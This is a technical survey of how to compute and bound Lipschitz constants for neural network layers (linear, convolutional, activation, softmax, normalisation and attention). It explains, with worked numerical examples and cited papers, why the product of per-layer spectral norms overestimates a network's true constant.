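Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, turn this crude bound into a precise one by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose:

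$$G_0 = W, \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t^\top G_t, \qquad \|W\|_2 \le \|G_t\|_F^{1/2^t}$$

Each step squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum inside the Frobenius norm. The root then undoes the squaring. For the rotation, the bound falls from 31.6 to 1.11 after five steps and 1.003 after ten. For $A$, the two methods close in on the spectral norm from opposite sides:

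| Rounds completed | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |
| 3 | 6.7082 | 6.7082 |

After two rounds, the norm must lie between 6.707 and 6.709. A user can stop Gram iteration at any point and still have an upper bound, apart from rounding errors. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each round of Gram iteration takes more computation and memory, because it multiplies and stores whole matrices. The entries also grow so fast that the program must rescale the matrix every round, then undo the scaling at the end to keep the result an upper bound.

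### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, called the kernel, across an image. At each position it turns a patch of $k \times k$ pixels with $c_{\text{in}}$ channels into $c_{\text{out}}$ numbers by multiplying it by a $c_{\text{out}} \times c_{\text{in}}k^2$ matrix $\hat K$, which is the kernel's weights rearranged into a matrix. The norm of $\hat K$ is easy to compute, and some training methods use it as the layer's constant. Delattre and colleagues call it a "loose proxy" for the norm of the convolution.

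The two norms differ because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood has nine weights of 1/9, so $\hat K$ has norm 1/3. The constant of the whole operation is nevertheless 1, or very close to it, because brightening every pixel by 0.1 brightens every pixel of the blurred image by the same amount, not a third of it, apart from effects at the border.

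In general, with a stride of 1 and zero or circular padding,

$$\|\hat K\|_2 \le \|\text{convolution}\|_2 \le k\,\|\hat K\|_2$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the layer can stretch a change confined to one patch by a factor of $\|\hat K\|_2$ at that patch's position. The right-hand inequality holds because each pixel belongs to at most $k^2$ patches, so the squared changes in all the patches add up to at most $k^2$ times the squared change in the image. The norm of the reshaped kernel therefore never exceeds the layer's constant, and for a 3 × 3 kernel it may be three times too small. With ten such layers, the product of their norms could be too small by a factor of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

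Increasing the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions, reduces the overlap. With stride $s$, each pixel belongs to at most $\lceil k/s \rceil^2$ patches, so the factor $k$ becomes $\lceil k/s \rceil$. For an 11 × 11 kernel with stride 4, the factor is 3 instead of 11. If the stride equals the kernel size, the patches do not overlap and $\|\hat K\|_2$ is exact. Vision transformers usually cut images into patches this way. A bound computed for stride 1 remains valid for any larger stride, because increasing the stride only deletes rows from the layer's matrix, which cannot increase its norm.

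Padding determines the values the kernel uses beyond the edge of the image. Circular padding takes them from the opposite edge, which makes the exact norm easier to compute. The Fourier transform then splits the convolution on an $n \times n$ image into $n^2$ separate matrices (50,176 for a 224 × 224 image), one for each spatial frequency and each of size $c_{\text{out}} \times c_{\text{in}}$. The layer's norm is the largest of their norms. Most convolutional networks pad with zeros instead, and the Fourier calculation does not apply to them.

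A constant computed for circular padding can be too small for zero padding. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) on a signal of five values has norm 3.618 with circular padding but 3.732 with zero padding. This kernel amplifies rapidly alternating signals most, but circular padding joins the ends of the signal, and the signs of an odd number of values cannot alternate all the way around. As the signal gets longer, both norms approach 4, the kernel's largest gain at any frequency. This gain is a valid bound for every length and both kinds of padding.

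Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extend Gram iteration to zero padding. They convolve the kernel with itself rather than multiplying the layer's large matrix by its transpose, and they use the sum of absolute values in place of the Frobenius norm. The calculation does not depend on the image size. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), every step gives a bound of 4.

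*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) also gives a bound that does not depend on the image size and holds for any padding. It treats the kernel as a four-way array with $h \times w$ spatial positions and multiplies the array's tensor norm by $\sqrt{hw}$. The tensor norm is the largest value the array can produce when combined with four unit vectors, one per dimension. This norm never exceeds the norm of a matrix made by reshaping the kernel, so the bound is at least as good as $k\|\hat K\|_2$. For the 3 × 3 blur, the bound is exactly 1. The four vectors must be allowed complex entries, because searching only over real vectors can give a number below the true norm, as it does for one kernel in the paper.

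### Activation functions

Most activation functions act on each number separately. Their Jacobian is diagonal, so the constant is the steepest slope and is the same in the Euclidean and maximum norms. ReLU, tanh and softplus all have the constant 1, as do leaky ReLU and ELU with their usual settings. Many calculations therefore use 1 for every activation, which is too low for GELU (about 1.13) and Swish (about 1.1). Both curves dip below zero for negative inputs and have a slope slightly above 1 over part of the positive range. In a chain of twelve GELU layers, using 1 instead of 1.13 makes the product of their constants about 4.3 times too small.

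The sigmoid function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that Scaman and Virmaux list it as 1. That bound is valid, but over twelve sigmoid layers it inflates the product by a factor of $4^{12}$, or about 17 million.

Gated activations, which many recent language models use, multiply two vectors entry by entry. Like squaring, multiplication has no global Lipschitz constant, since the effect of a change in one factor is proportional to the other factor. A bound for a gated layer therefore requires limits on the size of both factors.

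### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores $x$ into probabilities $s$ by setting $s_i = e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in every $p$-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. Many papers use 1, and at least one gives 1/4, which is too low.

The proof is short. The Jacobian has $s_i(1 - s_i)$ on the diagonal and $-s_i s_j$ elsewhere. The probabilities other than $s_i$ sum to $1 - s_i$, so the absolute values in row $i$ add up to

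$$s_i(1 - s_i) + s_i \sum_{j \ne i} s_j = 2 s_i (1 - s_i) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The largest row sum is the matrix's norm when inputs and outputs are both measured in the maximum norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its column sums have the same bound. A general inequality then extends this bound to the other norms. In the Euclidean case, the spectral norm of any matrix is at most the square root of the product of its largest row sum and its largest column sum. This also gives a quick upper bound for any linear layer, which for the matrix $A$ is $\sqrt{9 \times 7} \approx 7.94$.

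Softmax's ratio of output change to input change comes closest to 1/2 when two entries share nearly all the probability equally, because a small change in their scores then moves probability directly from one to the other. To test whether this happens in real models, Nair took attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 questions about everyday physics, added small random changes and recorded the largest ratio. It was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, giving tightness ratios of 1.0002 and 1.001. On the class scores of the image classifier ResNet-50, the ratios stayed well below 1/2.

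Multiplying the scores by an inverse temperature $\lambda$ before the softmax changes its constant to $\lambda/2$. A language model that samples at temperature 0.1 has $\lambda = 10$, so its softmax constant is 5. Nair tested this scaling on a reinforcement learning policy with two possible actions and $\lambda = 4$, and measured a ratio of 1.9996 against a bound of 2.

### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ entries, divides by their spread $s$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset $\beta_i$:

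$$y_i = \gamma_i \frac{x_i - \mu}{s} + \beta_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) proves that the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian is at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/s$.

The token (1, 2, 3) has a spread of 0.82, so with gains of 1, a tiny change to it can grow by a factor of 1.22. For (10, 20, 30) the factor is only 0.12, although the normalised output is almost the same. The token (99.99, 100, 100.01) has a much greater length than either, but its spread is about 0.009 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common choice, so a tiny change to it can grow by a factor of 114.

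Since $s$ is never smaller than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, layer normalisation has the global bound $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 316 for gains of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. A local bound is often much smaller and requires only the spread of the token at the centre of the region. Moving a token by a Euclidean distance $\delta$ changes its spread by at most $\delta/\sqrt{d}$. If a token with 768 entries has a spread of 0.5, every token within distance 1 of it has a spread of at least 0.464, so the constant there is at most 2.16 times the largest gain.

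When a sequence contains several tokens, the token with the smallest spread determines the constant, so the overall size of the activations can be a misleading guide to it. In a small transformer block, Buehlmaier scaled down the input to the normalisation layers by factors of up to about 300, and the norm of the block's Jacobian rose from 0.24 to 981. The product of this norm and the smallest token spread stayed between 2.2 and 4.2 throughout.

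RMS normalisation, a common alternative, does not subtract the mean. Its constant depends on the token's root-mean-square size instead of its spread, so the constant is small for a token such as (99.99, 100, 100.01). After training, batch normalisation divides each channel by a fixed number, which makes it a linear layer. Its constant is the largest ratio of a channel's gain to that channel's divisor.

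A product of Lipschitz constants must include a network's normalisation layers to be a bound for that network. If each of twelve layers in a chain begins with a normalisation whose constant is 2, leaving these out makes the product 4,096 times too small. Some theoretical work studies a simplified architecture. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer's Lipschitz constant to bound how much a model can memorise from its prompt, but omits layer normalisation from its definition "for simplicity". A constant calculated for that definition does not apply to a standard transformer.

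### Why attention has no global constant

Dot-product self-attention updates each token with a weighted average over all the tokens. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $N$ tokens. A single attention head computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = P X W_V, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(X A X^\top), \qquad A = \frac{W_Q W_K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weights, $d$ is the head width, and softmax acts on each row. Row $i$ of $P$ contains the probabilities with which token $i$ attends to the others.

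Softmax has the constant 1/2 and $W_V$ is linear, yet the combination has no global constant. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $r$ and $-r$, and set $A$ and $W_V$ to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens, and its output is their average, 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a tiny number $t$, its scores for the other two become $tr$ and $-tr$. Attention shifts towards $r$ and away from $-r$, and the output becomes approximately

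$$\frac{t}{3} + \frac{2r^2 t}{3}$$

The change has grown by a factor of 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$. One factor of $r$ comes from the scores and the other from the values that the head averages. With longer vectors, the covariance of the tokens under the attention probabilities replaces $2r^2/3$, and it is unbounded unless the tokens are bounded.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and they derived the Jacobian formula that later bounds build on. Their own bound, as Buehlmaier notes, is for a variant called L2 attention, which scores tokens by distance instead of dot product. In that variant, tokens far from the one attending to them receive exponentially small weights, so they cannot have a large effect on the average.

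### Local bounds for attention

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) compares its new bound for standard attention with two from 2024. All three bound the spectral norm of one head's Jacobian.

The bound of Hu and colleagues is

$$N(N+1)\,\|X\|_F^2\,\big(\|W_V\|\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\| + \|W_V\|\big)$$

If every token has norm at most $R$, then $\|X\|_F^2$ can be as large as $NR^2$, so the bound grows with the cube of the sequence length. In this form, the bound also fails for very small inputs because it tends to zero as the tokens shrink. Attention then averages the tokens and multiplies the result by $W_V$, which has Lipschitz constant $\|W_V\|$.

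Castin, Ablin and Peyré obtained a much better dependence on length. For tokens of length at most $R$, their bound is

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4N+1) + N}$$

It grows with the square root of the sequence length and, for large tokens, with the square of their size. According to Meyer and colleagues, it also holds for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They add that the growth with $\sqrt{N}$ is unavoidable up to a certain length, which depends exponentially on $R^2$. For very long sequences there is a bound that does not contain $N$ at all:

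$$\|W_V\|\,(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}$$

If $\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$ and $R = 1$, this bound is smaller than the bound of Castin and colleagues for sequences of 59 or more tokens. If $R = 2$, it is smaller only for sequences of at least about 7.7 million tokens.

Yudin and colleagues use the attention probabilities themselves. Their bound at an input $X$ is

$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\Big)$$

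where $M_i$ is the Jacobian of softmax for token $i$. Its norm is small if the token attends almost entirely to one other token, or if it spreads its attention evenly over many. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest probabilities in the row, the norm is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$. This is 0.5 for two tokens with probability 0.5 each, at most 0.02 if one token receives 0.99, and $1/N$ for equal attention to $N$ tokens.

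The factor $\|X\|^2$ can reach $NR^2$, so in the worst case this bound grows linearly with sequence length, faster than that of Castin and colleagues. On a large vision transformer with 196 tokens and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it was nevertheless tighter than the earlier bounds across all heads and layers. Yudin and colleagues also improve the bound that depends only on $N$ and $R$, to

$$\|W_V\|\big(\sqrt{N} + 2\sqrt{N}\,R^2\|A\|\big)$$

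With 196 tokens and all weight norms in the formulas set to 1, the bounds are:

| Bound | Tokens of length at most 1 | Tokens of length at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 million | 61 million |
| Castin and colleagues | 54 | 196 |
| Independent of sequence length | 30 | 38,752 |
| Yudin and colleagues, from $N$ and $R$ | 42 | 126 |
| Yudin and colleagues, equal attention to all tokens | 3 | 9 |
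| Yudin and colleagues, attention split between two tokens | up to 210 | up to 798 |

The last two rows apply only at inputs with those attention patterns. Attention can change with the input, so a Lipschitz bound for a region must use the worst pattern in that region. Evaluating the formula at a set of test images therefore gives an estimate for the region, not a bound. Replacing $\|M_i\|$ by 1/2 and $\|P\|$ by its largest possible value, $\sqrt{N}$, makes the formula valid wherever $\|X\|$ stays below the value used, but the result no longer benefits from knowing the attention pattern.

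Attention layers usually have several heads. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. Yudin and colleagues add up the constants of the heads. The square root of the sum of the squared constants is also a valid bound for the concatenated outputs, and for sixteen heads with equal constants it is a quarter as large. Multiplying either bound by the norm of the final matrix gives a bound for the whole layer.

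In most transformers, a normalisation layer comes directly before attention and limits the size of the tokens. With gains of 1 and no offsets, a normalised token with 1,024 entries has length at most 32. For 196 such tokens and weight norms of 1, the improved bound from $N$ and $R$ is about 28,700 for one head. Normalisation makes the attention bound finite for all inputs, but that bound must also be multiplied by the normalisation layer's own constant. With the global value of 316, the combined bound is about 9 million. On a ball of inputs where every token has a spread of at least 0.5, it is about 57,000.

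The table lists the constants in the Euclidean norm.

| Component | Constant or bound | Where it holds | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Spectral norm of the weight matrix | All inputs | Treating an unfinished power iteration as an upper bound |
| Convolution, stride 1 | At most $k$ times the norm of the reshaped kernel | All inputs, with zero or circular padding | Leaving out the factor $k$ |
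| Convolution, stride equal to kernel size | Norm of the reshaped kernel | All inputs, without overlapping patches | Using the same formula for smaller strides |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 | All inputs | Assuming that all other activations also have the constant 1 |
| GELU, Swish | About 1.13 and 1.1 | All inputs | Using 1, which is too low |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | All inputs | Using 1, which is valid but loose |
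| Softmax | $\lambda/2$ | All inputs, for inverse temperature $\lambda$ | Forgetting the temperature |
| Layer normalisation | Largest gain divided by smallest token spread | Convex regions where no spread is smaller; for all inputs, use $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ as the spread | Leaving the layer out of the product |
| Batch normalisation after training | Largest ratio of gain to divisor among the channels | All inputs | Using the gain alone |
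| Dot-product attention, one head | $\|W_V\|(\sqrt{N} + 2\sqrt{N}R^2\|A\|)$ | $N$ tokens of length at most $R$ | Quoting a constant without a limit on token size |

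## Why the product of spectral norms overshoots

The product of the stages' Lipschitz constants equals the constant of the whole pipeline only if every stage in turn stretches the same small change by its maximum factor. Each constant measures the stretching at the input point and in the direction where that stage stretches most. The next stage may shrink the resulting change, respond weakly at the point it receives, or never receive the input at which it would stretch most.

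### Misaligned directions

Suppose two linear stages have the matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1/10)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1/10, 10)$ both have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. The first stage stretches horizontal changes by a factor of 10 and shrinks vertical changes by the same factor, and the second stage reverses both effects. The product $W_2 W_1$ is therefore the identity matrix, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

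Whether the product is exact depends on how the singular vectors of the two stages align. A matrix's first right singular vector $v$ is the unit input direction that the matrix stretches most, and its first left singular vector $u$ is the direction of the resulting output. The first stage turns $v_1$ into a vector of length $\|W_1\|$ along $u_1$. If each matrix has a single largest singular value, the product of the norms is exact if and only if $u_1$ lies along $v_2$, because only then does the second stage stretch this vector by its full norm. In the example, $u_1$ is horizontal and $v_2$ is vertical. A rotation between the two stages changes the alignment without changing either norm. Rotating by 45 degrees raises the true constant from 1 to about 71, and rotating by 90 degrees raises it to 100.

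In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study chains of square matrices whose product is the identity. They prove that the product bound equals 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. The bound is at least the condition number of every matrix in the chain, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The condition number of $W_1$ is 100, so the bound is at least 100 for any later stages that undo $W_1$.

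In a ReLU network, an activation layer sits between the two matrices. Its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which can delete entries of $u_1$ and so turn it slightly towards $v_2$. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the size of this effect for random vectors. Two random unit vectors with $n$ entries have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and keeping only the entries where their signs agree raises it to $1/\pi$, about 0.32, for large $n$. If the first singular value of each matrix dominates the others, the product bound is therefore too high by a factor of at least about $\pi$ per activation layer. For five linear layers, which have four activation layers between them, the factor is at least about $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

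Larger second singular values weaken this result, because a change can also pass through the second singular direction. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first in every matrix, Scaman and Virmaux's formula guarantees only that the product overshoots by a factor of at least 1.85 per activation layer. If it is half the first, the formula doesn't guarantee any overshoot.

Training can align singular vectors that start out random. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) proves that in networks without activation functions, $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ line up as the weights grow. The squared cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 minus a constant divided by the squared norm of the later layer. Each layer's largest singular value also becomes much larger than the rest, so the product of the spectral norms becomes a nearly exact bound. The proof does not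 cover ReLU networks.

### Inactive units

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and the product bound uses 1 for every unit. Kuang and colleagues give a two-unit chain in which this is as wrong as possible:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$$

The first output $y$ is never negative, so the second unit's input is never positive and $z$ is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product of the spectral norms gives a bound of $10^6$.

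Units that are active at different inputs also loosen the bound. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Its input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) both have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. The bound would be exact if a change in $x$ could pass through both units and the effects added up, but no input makes both units active. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute $|x|$, while the product bound rises to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

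Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound for a single layer with a square weight matrix is exact for almost every choice of weights and biases, because some input brings every unit to its steepest slope at once. The first layer of the network for $|x|$ doesn't have a square matrix, since its two units share one input, and its constant is 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$. With square matrices, the bound starts to become loose when a second matrix combines the units' outputs after the activation function.

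### Biases

A bias shifts the input at which a unit becomes active. The product bound does not depend on the biases, but the true constant can depend on them heavily. Kuang and colleagues show this with a network of $d$ hidden units, where $d$ is even:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (-1)^i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_i)$$

All the input weights are 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. With $d$ units, both weight vectors have Euclidean norm $\sqrt{d}$, so the product bound is $d$ (100 for 100 units), whatever the biases.

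If all the biases are 1, the units cancel in pairs and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the 50 units with negative output weights are active for $x$ between −1 and 1. Their slopes add up, so the constant is 50. The biases can also spread the pairs out, so that at any input at most one pair has one unit active and the other inactive. The function is a descending staircase with sloping steps, and its constant is 1. The last two networks have the same weights, but their constants differ by a factor of $d/2$, which grows with the width.

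The same happens with smooth activation functions. For a tanh network of 100 units with a product bound of 100, Kuang and colleagues choose biases that give a Lipschitz constant of 0 and others that give at least 29. Their sine network sums 100 terms of the form $\sin(x + b_i)$. The bound of 100 is exact if all the biases are zero. If the biases alternate between 0 and $\pi$, neighbouring terms cancel and the constant is 0. Both sine networks have the same weights, so a method that uses only the weights must return at least 100 for each.

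### Rescaling

For any positive $\lambda$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda x) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Kuang and colleagues use this to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has the constant $\sqrt{2}$. With all weights equal to 1, the first matrix is the identity and the second is (1, 1), so the product bound is also $\sqrt{2}$. Rescaling the first unit by $\lambda$ gives

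$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix} \lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right\| \cdot \left\|\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\lambda} & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right\| = \lambda\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1}$$

For $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 1,000, although the function is the same. Rescaling both units by the same $\lambda$ would leave the bound unchanged because the two factors would cancel, so only uneven scaling affects it. Kuang and colleagues lowered the product bound of a small trained digit classifier from 26.78 to 21.94 by rescaling alone, so uneven scaling accounted for a modest part of that bound.

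### Unreachable inputs

A stage's constant covers every input in a region, but the previous stage may produce only some of them. Kuang and colleagues describe a unit that responds only inside a window:

$$z = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - a - \mathrm{ReLU}(w - a)\big)$$

The output is constant at $\alpha(b - a)$ for $w$ below $a$, falls at rate $\alpha$ between $a$ and $b$, and is zero above $b$. With $\alpha = 10^6$, the Lipschitz constant is one million if the previous stage's values extend into the interval between $a$ and $b$, and 0 if they all lie on one side of it. A bound computed without the range of $w$ must use one million.

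Layer normalisation is a more common example. With gains of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, its global Lipschitz constant is 316. If the previous stage never outputs a token with a spread below 0.5, the norm of the layer's Jacobian is at most 2 at every token it receives. The end-to-end bound can then use 2 instead of 316 on any convex region of pipeline inputs, because the chain rule evaluates the layer's Jacobian only at tokens that the previous stage outputs.

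### Separating the causes

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, place a third number between the true constant and the product of the norms. At any input, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is

$$W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1} D_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1 W_0$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The true constant is the largest norm among the patterns of zeros and ones that occur over whole regions of inputs. The middle number, $K$, is the largest norm over all patterns, whether or not any input produces them. The product of the norms, which Pintore and Després call the "worst bound", is at least as large as $K$.

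| Network | True constant | $K$ | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$, ReLU, $W_2$ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 0 | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 alternating units, equal biases | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 alternating units, staircase biases | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), first unit rescaled by 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1,000 |

$K$ is smaller than the product bound because misalignment and rescaling keep every pattern of active units below the product. Biases and unreachable inputs rule out some patterns that the weights alone would allow, which makes the true constant smaller than $K$. Checking every pattern to find $K$ is impractical even for small networks, since a network with 200 hidden units has $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, patterns.

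### How the loss compounds with depth

Random matrices show how quickly small losses accumulate. Take square weight matrices of width $n$ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the norm of one such matrix approaches 2, so the product bound for $L$ linear layers approaches $2^L$. The norm of the product matrix approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}}$$

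*Product of Ginibre matrices* (2011) derives the range of the squared singular values, whose upper end is the fraction under the root. *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2014) describes how the largest values behave near that end when the matrix entries are complex. For ten layers of width 1,000, its formula implies that the largest squared singular value differs from its limit of 28.5 by an amount on the order of 1. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) applies the same limit to the weights of neural networks.

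| Linear layers | Product bound | Norm of the product matrix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 | 192 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.46 | 140,000 |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 11.7 | $9.6 \times 10^{13}$ |

Each matrix doubles the length of a change in its most-stretched direction, but on average it leaves the length of a random vector about the same. Because the matrices are independent, the next matrix usually does not double that change again. The input that the whole chain stretches most gains a little length at several layers, and when the number of layers $L$ is large, its total stretch is about $\sqrt{eL}$. The product of spectral norms does not overshoot for random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Pennington and colleagues point out that all the singular values of their product are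 1 at any depth.

ReLU layers widen the gap. At a typical input of a random network, half the units are inactive, so the weights need a variance of $2/n$ to keep signals from shrinking. Each matrix then has a norm of about $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, and the product bound for ten layers is 32,768, which is 32 times the bound in the linear case. The formula of Pennington and colleagues gives a norm of only about 7.4 for the Jacobian at a typical input. The inactive units cancel most of the effect of the larger weights in the network itself, but the bound does not account for them.

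### What theory proves about random ReLU networks

The Jacobian at a typical input gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Two papers limit the constant over all inputs for networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of width $N$ and one output. The hidden weights are Gaussian with variance $2/N$ and the output weights have variance 1. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the product bound for such a network is about

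$$\sqrt{2}\,(2\sqrt{2})^{L-1}\sqrt{N}$$

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* that, for a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer, the true constant lies with high probability between $\sqrt{d}/(4\sqrt{2})$ and a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{d}$. This holds for almost any width $N$ and any distribution of biases. The product bound, however, is about $\sqrt{2N}$, so it grows with the width. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, it is about 1,430, while the gradient at a typical input has length about 10. The product overshoots because most of the output weight vector, which has length $\sqrt{N}$, lies outside the small part of the hidden layer's $N$ dimensions that changes to the input can reach.

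For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of $\sqrt{d}/4$ and an upper bound containing the factor $(3\sqrt{2})^L$. These bounds left open whether the true Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth, as the product bound does.

It does not, at least in very wide networks without biases. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that with high probability the constant is of order

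$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

meaning that it lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the expression by 2.4 and the product bound by about $5 \times 10^{44}$. The upper half of the proof covers the sphere of inputs with a fine grid of points. If two inputs are close, few units differ in whether they are active, so the Jacobian changes little between grid points. The proof then has to control the Jacobian only on the grid, where random-matrix estimates apply, and it never multiplies the layers' norms.

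Dirksen and colleagues also find that the gradient at a single fixed input has length of order $\sqrt{d}$. Taking the maximum over all inputs increases this by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. In these networks, therefore, almost all of the gap between the product bound and a measured sensitivity comes from the looseness of the bound.

The theorem requires a width of at least a fixed multiple of $dL^6\ln(eL)$, which is about 330 million for 100 inputs and ten hidden layers. The upper limit alone requires at least a fixed multiple of $dL^4\ln^2(eL)$, which is about 11 million for the same network. Practical networks are much narrower, so the result describes a limiting case and does not certify any of them.

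Biases cannot lower the constant of a ReLU network below that of the same network without biases, because they become negligible for inputs far from the origin, where $f(tx)/t$ approaches the output of the bias-free network as $t$ grows. Setting all the biases to zero therefore gives the smallest possible constant, which is 0 in the alternating network of Kuang and colleagues. Dirksen and colleagues use the same fact to extend their lower bound to arbitrary biases. Their upper bound becomes a multiple of $\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$ for common bias distributions, such as a fixed Gaussian with mean zero, so random biases can change the constant far less than the specially chosen ones above.

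These results also correct an earlier reading of the product bound, because they show that the bound can grow with depth while the true Lipschitz constant shrinks. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) shows that the expected product bound of a Gaussian network grows exponentially with depth once the weights' standard deviation exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and concludes that the network's attainable expressiveness does too. At a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound doubles with every layer. But the hidden weights of a ReLU network are then smaller than those of Dirksen and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so in a wide network without biases, the true constant shrinks by nearly that factor with each added layer.

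### Whole sub-networks as stages

Suppose an engineer knows the exact constant of each sub-network in a pipeline. The constant depends only on the function that a stage computes, so inactive units, cancelling biases and badly scaled weights inside a stage no longer loosen the bound. Only the connections between stages can. For the ten random linear layers, whose product matrix has norm 5.34, grouping the layers gives:

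| Grouping | Exact constant of each stage | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stages of one layer | 2 | 1,024 |
| Five stages of two layers | 2.60 | 118 |
| Two stages of five layers | 3.86 | 14.9 |

Misaligned directions remain a problem at each connection between stages. The constants for $W_1$ and $W_2$ are each exact, but the product of those constants is still 100 times too large. The example also involves uneven rescaling, because the first stage produces its two outputs in different units and the second converts them back. This can happen between any two stages, with or without ReLU.

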